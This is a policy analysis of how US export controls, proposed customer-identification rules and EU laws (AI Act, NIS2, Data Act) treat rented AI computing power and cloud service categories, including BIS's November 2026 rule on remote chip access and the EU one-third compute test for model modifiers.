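A regulator could classify a product by its most permissive feature, so that the whole product counts as infrastructure if any part of it lets customers run their own code. This rule is simple to apply and stops a provider from hiding a large training service inside a product that is mostly something else. But it covers every assistant with a sandbox, and probably a lot of older software too. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* interprets the "not predefined" clause as excluding online spreadsheets,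 because a spreadsheet performs predefined tasks. But popular online spreadsheets also let users write scripts, so the most-permissive-feature rule would cover them.

Identity checks would be expensive and do almost nothing for AI oversight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that each check would cost $39, so the provider of an assistant with 100 million foreign users would pay $3.9 billion. Many providers would instead remove the sandbox or make it run on the user's own computer. The Commerce Department could reduce the burden with exemptions. Trump's 2021 order, as BIS summarises it, lets the department exempt a "specific type of Account" as well as whole companies. But the department would then have to keep up with each new feature that any software company added.

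Classifying products by their main purpose would avoid that problem. An assistant exists to answer questions and do tasks, so the rule would not cover it, while HyperPod exists to train models and would be covered. But this test can miss a rare use that is important. Out of 10,000 customers of a general AI platform, 9,999 might buy answers from finished models while one trains a model on 50,000 chips. A platform like Vertex AI, which sells both model answers and training, arguably has no main purpose. The provider also writes the product's description and holds the usage data, so a regulator disputing the stated purpose would have to rely on the provider's evidence.

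The remaining option is to classify each feature separately. Google would have duties towards a customer when the customer used custom training, but not when the same customer bought answers from a finished model. This option gives the most sensible results for the services described here, and providers already make many of the necessary distinctions when they bill customers. Thinking Machines, for instance, charges separately for reading text, generating it and training on it, so it knows which customers use each service.

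Covering individual features would be more work for both the regulator and providers, however. The regulator would have to describe each feature in terms that would still apply after a redesign, and providers would have to watch for customers who started using a covered one. Customers can also combine features to do more than any one of them allows. A customer might use an endpoint to generate training examples, a training API to fine-tune a model on them, and a serverless function to run the result. A rule with a threshold would have to count operations across all of these, or customers could stay under the threshold by spreading their work.

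### Relabelling infrastructure as a managed service

If a rule covers infrastructure but not managed platforms, a provider can avoid it by managing slightly more of its service. On a cluster that it now rents out directly, it could install the operating system, withhold the administrator password and give customers a web page for submitting jobs. Customers would still use the same chips and training programs to produce the same models.

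The provider's incentive to offer a service outside the rule comes from customers that would pay extra for it because they would fail the identity check, would need a licence or don't want the government to know what they are training. Skipping the check would itself save the provider only $39 on an order worth $160 million. If one provider attracted these customers, it could put pressure on its competitors to follow.

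Some of these moves are easier to block than others. The federal definition already includes some managed products, so withholding a password might not be enough to avoid it. A rule covering any service that lets customers run their own code would also reach managed training and serverless functions. A determined provider could then copy Tinker and leave the customer's code on the customer's computer. The extra operations and delay that Tinker's users accept for a private loss function give some idea of how this would burden customers. A large developer would lose more, because it could no longer design new kinds of model or write its own low-level code for the chips. A smaller company that only wanted to retrain an existing model might hardly notice the difference.

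Drafters can also make the label irrelevant. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, an export-control rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, contained a warning for companies providing infrastructure services "or other computing products or services" to help train certain AI models for customers based outside a list of approved countries. Those words would cover HyperPod, Vertex AI and a version of Tinker that could train whole models. The warning would not burden online spreadsheets, because it applied only to help with training models whose weights the rule controlled, meaning unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) reports that BIS rescinded most of the rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

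That wording also has a drawback, because it requires the provider to know something about the model, and a company that only rents out machines often does not. It can count the operations it supplied but cannot easily tell whether they all went into one model or whether the customer plans to publish the weights. A company running a training API can tell from its own records whether the operations went into one model, but it would have to ask the customer about plans to publish the weights.

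## Export controls and rented computing power

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods to certain places or people. Until recently, US controls on AI chips applied to buying chips but not to renting them, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's H100s could legally rent thousands of them in Singapore or Virginia. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was an early attempt to change this, but BIS never enforced it. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Formally, it regulates the chips and treats rental only as one use of them, which explains much of what it covers and misses.

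### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, apply to goods, software and technical information. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how it reads the regulations, that they did not cover computing capacity supplied through a grid or cloud. It reaffirmed that position in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In its view, a company that put software on a US server and let people abroad use it exported nothing, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

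Suppose a company in Singapore sells a chip to a buyer in Beijing. The buyer can install it anywhere, resell it or take it apart. If the company rents out the chip instead, the customer sends code and data to Singapore and receives results. The chip stays there, so on BIS's reading nothing has been exported.

Under this reasoning, the difference between infrastructure and software services was irrelevant, because only what crossed the border mattered. A customer running its own code on 1,000 rented chips and a customer using a finished application were both outside the regulations, because neither received a controlled item.

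The gap became valuable once BIS began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. From November 2023, BIS also required a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company (a "D:5 company", like its parent) therefore needed a licence to buy H100s, but could rent them without one from a locally owned data centre in Singapore.

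The best-known company in this market is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre business that Nvidia supplies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after acknowledging a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), which cites The Hill. The new rule came out days later, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have hastened the rule but did not start it, since The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had already described the drafting in August.

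BIS had been considering the problem for much longer. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the chip controls, it asked the public how it should deal with customers who develop AI models through an infrastructure provider. SIIA (2024), a software-industry association, replied that other rules were in place or on the way, and that overlapping rules would make it harder for American firms to compete abroad. BIS proposed its customer-identification rule that same month, but the proposal would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips once the provider had checked its identity.

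### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with rented computing power in two ways, and neither required BIS to withdraw its 2009 opinion.

One was its control on model weights. A customer who trained an advanced unpublished model on rented American chips could need a licence to take the weights abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security told infrastructure providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider should either apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to apply. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) pointed out that a provider that ignored the problem risked aiding and abetting a violation. But a customer who left the weights on the provider's servers in the US and only queried the model from abroad would not have exported them.

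The other way was to attach a condition to chip sales. The rule listed 18 places, including the US, Japan, Taiwan and much of western Europe, where certain buyers could receive chips on easier terms. In return, a buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside those places, "including through the provision of Infrastructure-as-a-Service ('IaaS') access", according to a summary on JD Supra. For shipments totalling more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first chip was shipped.

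That certification treated renting out a chip as a kind of transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion. BIS could hold both positions because the buyer was making a promise in exchange for the chips. The regulations still did not cover computing capacity as such. The certification named only infrastructure services, so a buyer could have argued that it could still sell a managed training platform or answers from a finished model.

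Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also warned in a policy statement that older controls might still apply to cloud providers. An exporter could need a licence to send chips to a foreign infrastructure provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for D:5 companies, and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters would rarely know this much before a model was trained.

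### The January 2026 rule on remote users

BIS again set conditions on chip sales in January 2026, in a rule that mainly made some exports to China easier. It had previously reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial. BIS (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP with limited memory bandwidth, if the applicant met certain conditions.

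Several of those conditions concerned who could use the chips after delivery. The company receiving the chips had to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant also had to give BIS a list of remote users that were in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company was based in one of those places. Officials could therefore consider future cloud customers before deciding whether to allow the sale.

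The list's accuracy depends on what the applicant knows about its customers, and a data centre may not know in January who will rent its chips in June. The list also applied only to companies seeking a licence under that policy, so a data centre in a country where H200s needed no licence could rent them to anyone.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) closed part of that gap by adding a new section, 744.24, to the export regulations. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever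 earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence", following a presidential order.

Section 744.24 is an end-use control, meaning that the need for a licence depends on what someone will do with an item. A licence is necessary to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if three things are true:

- The chips are for use in a data centre that will give "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power".
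- That access is "to or for" a D:5 company.
- The party making the transaction has "knowledge" of this.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s. The headquarters test applies to both the company and its ultimate parent, so it covers a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia. It seems not to cover a start-up with no Chinese parent that has moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, even if Chinese investors hold most of the shares. Some AI model companies instead ban customers based on Chinese ownership.

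The words "indirect" and "or for" extend the rule beyond the company that signs the contract. If a Singapore company rents 1,000 chips and sublets them to a company in Beijing, the data centre is indirectly supplying computing power to a D:5 company. If the Singapore company instead trains a model as its Chinese client instructs and delivers the weights, it is using the computing power for the client.

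#### How the licence works over time

A Norwegian operator orders 2,000 H100s and tells the exporter that a Beijing company will rent half of them. The exporter now knows the end use and needs a licence. BIS would decide on the application case by case.

If the operator has no Chinese customers when the chips arrive, the exporter needs no licence under section 744.24. If a Beijing company asks a year later to use 1,000 chips, the operator needs a licence before serving it, because the rule treats the change of use as a new transaction even though the chips stay in the same building. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to someone who had no part in the original export. An operator also cannot avoid the rule by putting American chips into foreign-made servers. Export law often exempts foreign products with a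 small share of US content, but section 744.24 has no such exemption.

"Knowledge" is as broad here as in the customer-identification proposal, so an exporter cannot avoid it by refusing to ask. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. In practice, a foreign data centre with more than 758 H100s now has to find out who its large customers' parent companies are, so the rule has created something close to a know-your-customer duty abroad.

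Operators that were already serving D:5 companies above the threshold on the day of publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This part of the rule comes closest to licensing the service itself, since the chips are already in place and nobody is proposing to move them or change their use. BIS's main leverage is that the operator will probably want more chips.

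The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows each user, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. China's large retail and social media companies can keep using chips abroad to serve their customers. But the same chips can be used at night to train a language model, and a provider renting out bare servers would have little evidence of their use beyond what the customer says. Measurements that distinguish training from inference would not be enough to identify the use, because recommender systems also involve both.

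The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A US cloud company could equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it rented 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company.

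The table shows how the changes affect several kinds of transaction. It assumes that no weapons or military controls apply and that the data centre has no other Chinese customers. Norway is not one of the countries for which the chips need a licence in any case.

| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys 1,000 H100s | Licence | Licence |
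| A Norwegian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence |
| It rents out 700 instead | No licence | No licence |
| It runs a Chinese retailer's recommender system on 1,000 | No licence | Exempt |
| It uses 1,000 to sell a Chinese company answers from a finished model | No licence | Unclear |
| A data centre in Virginia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No licence | No licence |

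### How much computing 12,000,000 TPP provides

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so its TPP is about the same at that length. It takes about 758 H100s to reach 12,000,000 TPP, and at the 2022 launch price they would have cost about $26 million. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the same total.

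To see what a customer could train with this capacity, divide the threshold by 16 to get its speed in 16-bit operations, and assume that the job achieves 40% of it:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second at full speed
- 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in practice
- 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 3 × 10¹⁷ = 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 386 days
- 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times as long, or about 10.6 years

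With 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the times would halve. A customer just below the threshold therefore could not realistically train a model like GPT-6 Astra, which would take about a century at 16 bits. But running 758 chips for 115 days would supply the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took. The customer could also fine-tune a trillion-weight model on 100 million words in about half an hour.

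The threshold is far lower than those in earlier US proposals. California's SB 1047, for example, would have set it at a computing speed about 130 times as high. One likely reason is that BIS is also worried about customers who run models rather than train them, and 758 chips can process a great many queries. A low threshold also makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a job across data centres. A company that stayed below the limit at each one would need chips in 43 data centres to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

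TPP, however, measures speed, not total work. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for five years does not, although it gets more than 1,200 times as much computing. The chip-hours in a provider's billing records would better measure what the customer could have trained. But anyone can calculate speed before the chips ship, when an exporter has to decide whether to apply for a licence.

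### What the wording leaves open

#### Service categories

BIS wrote the licence requirement in terms of access to computing power and did not mention infrastructure, platforms or software. A provider therefore does not avoid the requirement by managing the customer's operating system or calling its product a platform. Bare server rental, managed training and serverless GPU functions all give customers access to computing power in the ordinary sense.

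A training API such as Tinker is a slightly harder case, because the customer's program stays on the customer's computer. But the provider's chips do the training that the customer directs, so the phrase "to or for" seems to cover it. The threshold would matter more than the category, because a Chinese company fine-tuning a model through such a service would usually need only a small fraction of 758 chips.

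#### Adding up customers

The 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including through digital connections. An operator therefore cannot stay below the limit by dividing one customer's chips between two buildings that it runs as one system.

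BIS is less clear about whether an operator must add together the computing power that different customers rent. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data centre. Each has about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. BIS's main requirement refers to access for "an entity", which suggests that each company has its own allowance. However, its description of later changes of use and the 90-day deadline refers to "companies", which suggests a single total for all three.

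If the aim is to prevent large training runs, it makes sense to count each customer separately, because three unrelated firms with 300 chips each are no more dangerous when they share a building. But a single developer could then set up three companies and rent through all of them. The rule's reference to indirect access would cover that arrangement only if the operator knew or suspected that the companies were acting together. Until BIS settles the question, a cautious operator will count all its D:5 customers together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves D:5 customers from the rest, and names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for public comments.

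On either reading, each operator counts only its own facilities. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 in all, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 14 months. It might train a single model on them with a method like DiLoCo. The definition seems to describe how operators connect their facilities, although one could argue that the developer's software had "linked" the data centres.

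#### Answers from a ready-made model

Suppose a Chinese company buys so many answers from a finished model that it takes 1,000 H100s abroad to produce them. The company sends prompts through an API and never controls a chip. The rule is unclear on whether the seller is providing "access to a significant volume of computing power".

On the broad reading, the rule covers a D:5 company that receives only the results, because the chips are still doing work for it. BIS says the rule is meant to limit the "training or running" of advanced models, and someone planning a cyberattack cares what the model can do, regardless of who administers the server. The words "direct or indirect" and "to or for" are also broad enough to include such a customer.

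On the narrower reading, such a customer buys text, and only the seller has access to the computing power. BIS describes its target as companies' ability to reach advanced *semiconductors* remotely, "including through connected cloud computing". "Running" a model could refer to a Chinese company that runs its own model on rented chips, which the rule plainly covers. The threshold also supports this reading, because TPP describes a set of chips. If a company rents 1,000 chips, they have a definite TPP, but a model company normally serves thousands of customers from one pool and assigns no chips to any of them. BIS's older opinions on software also offer some support. The Wiley alert concludes that the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position considerably without entirely overturning it.

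The narrow reading fits ordinary API sales better. It is less convincing when a model company reserves 1,000 chips for one Chinese customer, as some providers do for large buyers who want guaranteed speed. Those chips have a definite total processing performance (TPP) and serve only that customer, even though the customer cannot choose the software.

If the broad reading is right, sellers would need a way to convert answers into TPP. If a trillion-weight model takes one chip-second to write a 500-word answer, 758 H100s at 40% utilisation could produce about 26 million answers a day, and very few customers buy that many. But if the seller had to add up the use of all its D:5 customers, a popular service could exceed the limit through thousands of small accounts. The company renting chips to the seller might need a licence too, since it would be giving those customers indirect access, usually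 without knowing who they were.

The answer matters only for models running abroad. A company could serve the same Chinese customers from chips in the United States without a licence under section 744.24. The rule also does not stop a European company from running a Chinese open-weight model for European customers, because it is not providing computing power to or for a D:5 company.

### The Remote Access Security Act

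Many of these difficulties arise because BIS has to regulate a service through the movement or use of a chip. The Remote Access Security Act would let it regulate remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December.

The bill would add remote access to the activities that export law can control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from a location other than the item's. The bill would not ban any rental directly, and would leave BIS to write the detailed rules.

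Under that definition, it would no longer matter whether anyone had shipped the chip or changed its use. BIS could require a licence for a Chinese company to use chips in Virginia, and could control rentals that had begun years earlier without threatening to withhold future chips. The bill would also give the policy a stronger legal basis than an agency rule that departs from the agency's own opinions.

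It would not settle whether using a finished model counts as using the chip that runs it. Someone who sends a prompt makes a distant chip do some work, so in a loose sense they use the chip over a network, but in the usual sense they are using a model. BIS would still have to decide which services to cover, and could write the distinction between rented chips and finished models into its rules.

In *Weekly*, the newsletter chipbriefing welcomes the bill but also argues that cloud providers should have a know-your-customer duty and report to the federal authorities. The two measures would work better together, because a licence requirement for Chinese customers achieves little if providers cannot recognise them, and an identity check alone does not stop anyone from renting.

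### Early effects and criticism

In early December 2026, the November rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, too short a time to show whether it had reduced Chinese companies' access to chips. Its first effect has been to give operators more to check. They now have to investigate their customers' parent companies and decide by February whether to seek a licence for existing D:5 customers or end the service. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, predicted in August that such a rule would add to the compliance work of cloud and data-centre companies in Southeast Asia. The rule is "interim final", which means that it already applies but BIS may revise it after the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

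Lawyers have questioned how the rule applies to data centres that already exist. Operators built them for Chinese customers when BIS's published position was that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS now makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those deployments. BIS can reply that the 2009 opinion was about computing capacity and did not guarantee anyone a supply of chips for a particular use. That reply supports a requirement for future shipments, but it is weaker against an operator that bought its chips lawfully, signed a five-year contract and now has 90 days to get permission to honour it.

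Supporters see the rule as closing an obvious loophole. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". US policy is less absolute than that. BIS has considered H200 sales to China case by case since January, and it now considers large rentals abroad the same way. The two policies are at least consistent, because a Chinese company can no longer avoid review just by renting the chips in Malaysia instead of importing them.

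The most serious gap is in the United States itself. Under both Biden and Trump, the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in American data centres (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). Section 744.24 does not change this, because a chip that a US data centre buys and keeps in the country has not been exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The November rule also abolished the control on model weights, so a Chinese company that trains a model in Virginia no longer needs a licence under that control to take the weights to China.

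American data centres could arguably be treated more leniently because US courts can order them to hand over records, the government can make them cut off a customer immediately, and the rental income goes to American companies. But investigators have to know which records to ask for, and the proposed duty to identify foreign customers has never taken effect. A Norwegian operator currently has to investigate a Beijing company before renting it 1,000 H100s, while an operator in Virginia has no equivalent duty under either rule.

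Foreign operators may also decide that Chinese customers are worth more than American chips, and buy from Chinese chipmakers instead. Egan and Heim had a similar worry about a blanket ban on Chinese customers. Case-by-case licensing is milder than a ban, but a slow or unpredictable process could have much the same effect. BIS has tried to discourage governments from helping operators evade the rule by saying it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on their supply of chips.

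## European rules on cloud services and AI models

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, puts duties on whoever is responsible for the model, whereas US rules on rented computing power put them on whoever supplies the machines or the chips. Under the AI Act, a developer has the same duties whether Europeans reach its model through an API, a download or a chatbot, so regulators rarely need to decide what kind of cloud service is delivering it. Other EU laws regulate cloud companies for reasons of security and competition, and two of them treat the service categories very differently.

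### How an API places a model on the market

The AI Act's duties for models apply to "general-purpose" ones, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this category. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, as a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions, such as a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which is too narrow to count.

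Three linked definitions in the Act settle who has the duties:

- A *provider* develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.
- *Placing on the market* means making the model available in the EU for the first time.
- *Making available* means supplying it "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

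A company can place a model on the market without giving anyone the weights, because supplying the model for use is enough. The Act's preamble lists APIs as one way to do so, and the Commission adds cloud services, chatbots on websites and mobile apps. A Californian developer that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells the model's answers to a customer in Lyon has placed its model on the EU market. The developer's location makes no difference. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the same wording on this point in the Act as amended in July 2026.

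A developer also cannot avoid the duties by selling only to companies outside the EU. If one of those companies builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the developer is still the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out use there. If the developer has ruled that out, the company selling the product becomes the model's provider.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models that anyone can download and use freely are exempt from the first two duties. A model available only through its developer's paid hosting service does not qualify.

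The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption does not apply to it. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 94 times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run begins, so the notification can arrive before the model exists. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%. Every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, a point that California's bill left ambiguous. Computing used to generate private training data counts, even if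 the developer discards most of the data, but computing used in failed experiments does not.

### What a company that only rents out machines must do

Suppose a developer in Paris rents 20,000 H100s for three months, trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells access to it through an API. The developer is the model's provider. The cloud company has none of a model provider's duties because it did not develop the model or put its name on it. It does not have to identify the developer, count the operations or tell the Commission about the training run.

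Similarly, if one company uploads its model to another company's online repository, the guidelines treat the developer as the provider. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should remain the provider of Claude when Amazon sells access to it, although the Commission says such questions need case-by-case assessment.

Some duties may still affect the cloud company indirectly. A developer that must protect its model's physical infrastructure but rents the servers cannot secure the data centre itself, so it has to get the owner to promise adequate security in the contract.

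Article 25 of the Act might also cover cloud providers. It concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for such a system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. "Services" could include rented computing, though the article seems aimed mainly at suppliers of AI components. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the rules for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027.

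### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

Under the Act's preamble, a company can fine-tune someone else's model into a new one, but the Act sets no threshold for how much change that takes. In its guidelines, the Commission says the modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

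The threshold for the Paris developer's model is a third of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 34% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take about 19 months to reach it and cost roughly $27 million. The threshold is about 28,000 times the computing needed to fine-tune a trillion-weight model on 100 million words.

When a modifier does not know how much computing went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise.

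| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold if the modifier knows this | Threshold if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small general-purpose model | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| The Paris developer's model | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The threshold is relative because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more operations. Under a fixed threshold, a company could become a provider by modifying a large model but not by modifying a small one in the same way. But the relative threshold has odd results for the largest models. A company with access to GPT-6 Astra's weights could use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify it without reaching the threshold, although a new model trained with a thirtieth of that compute would count as a systemic risk.

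The test can also leave nobody responsible for a model's systemic risks. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is over the threshold. But based on compute alone, the first developer is still under it, and the second company is not a provider because it used less than a third of the original amount.

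A more serious weakness is that a modification that uses little compute can still be dangerous, as with the removal of Llama 2 Chat's safety training. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the European Commission could argue that such a change significantly increases systemic risk and makes the modifier a provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that had relied on this statement would have a good defence, though neither the FAQ nor the Commission's guidelines are legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

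A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier takes on the full set of safety duties. The European Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold for now and describes the test as "primarily forward-looking". The July 2025 guidelines appear to be still in force and unrevised as of December 2026.

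#### Customers of hosted fine-tuning

With hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear who is modifying the model. When the fine-tuning is done through an API, an important factor may be who controls the weights, according to a footnote in the guidelines. A company that fine-tunes its own closed model for a customer and keeps the weights may therefore count as the modifier, and its existing duties for the model would then cover the new version.

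A customer of a training API such as Tinker is a stronger candidate for model provider, because it directs the training and can often download the result. But at Tinker's price for its largest model, 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning would cost about $850 million. Hardly any customer of either kind of service will become a model provider under the one-third test.

Customers are more likely to take on duties because of what they use the model for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that someone who modifies an AI *system* so that it becomes high-risk may become its new provider. This rule has no compute threshold, so a firm that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could become a provider with little or no fine-tuning.

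### NIS2 covers every kind of cloud service

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for companies on which the economy depends. It defines a cloud computing service broadly, as on-demand remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", and its preamble lists IaaS, PaaS and SaaS as examples. Providers of all three must manage security risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. Most small companies are exempt.

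The drafters knew the differences between these services. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts cloud services into infrastructure, platform and application, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). But the differences don't matter much for this purpose, because a hospital that cannot open its patient records has the same problem whether the fault is in a rented server or a finished application.

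NIS2 has a separate category for data centre services, which covers the colocation companies that NIST's scheme leaves out. This category may also matter for large AI training jobs, because the cloud definition might not cover a three-year lease of dedicated servers, which is not obviously "elastic" or "shareable". The company running the data centre would still have security duties.

None of this shows the authorities who is training AI models. NIS2 requires companies that register domain names to collect and verify their customers' names and contact details, but it does not require the same check on a company renting 100,000 AI chips. The US customer-identification proposal left out domain registration companies.

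### The Data Act separates bare infrastructure from the rest

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers. It covers IaaS, PaaS and SaaS under the name "data processing services". Providers can require at most two months' notice from customers who want to leave, and they may not charge for switching from 12 January 2027 onwards.

Article 30 divides the services into two groups. The first covers services "limited to infrastructural elements such as servers, networks and the virtual resources" needed to operate them, without access to "the operating services, software and applications" that run on them. Providers in this group must take all reasonable measures in their power to help a departing customer achieve "functional equivalence", meaning that the same input should give a materially comparable result for features that the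 old and new services share.

Providers of every other service must instead offer open interfaces free of charge and follow EU interoperability standards once these exist. Where there is no standard, they must export the customer's data in a common machine-readable format on request.

This distinction makes sense for competition. Rented servers are much alike, so a customer can reasonably expect its software to work as well after a move. Two accounting applications may have quite different features, so a departing customer can expect at most to take its records along. The distinction is based on how interchangeable the products are, which has little to do with whether customers can train AI models on them.

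The Data Act's wording is hard to apply to services near the line between infrastructure and other cloud services. Customers often rent a virtual machine with an operating system chosen from the provider's menu. On a literal reading, the provider is giving access to an operating system, so one of the most familiar infrastructure products would not count as infrastructure. A more sensible reading would classify a service by whether the provider or the customer runs the software after delivery. Even then, a managed cluster such as Amazon's HyperPod, where the two share that work, could be classified either way. The Act has not applied long enough for the EU's highest court to have settled such questions.

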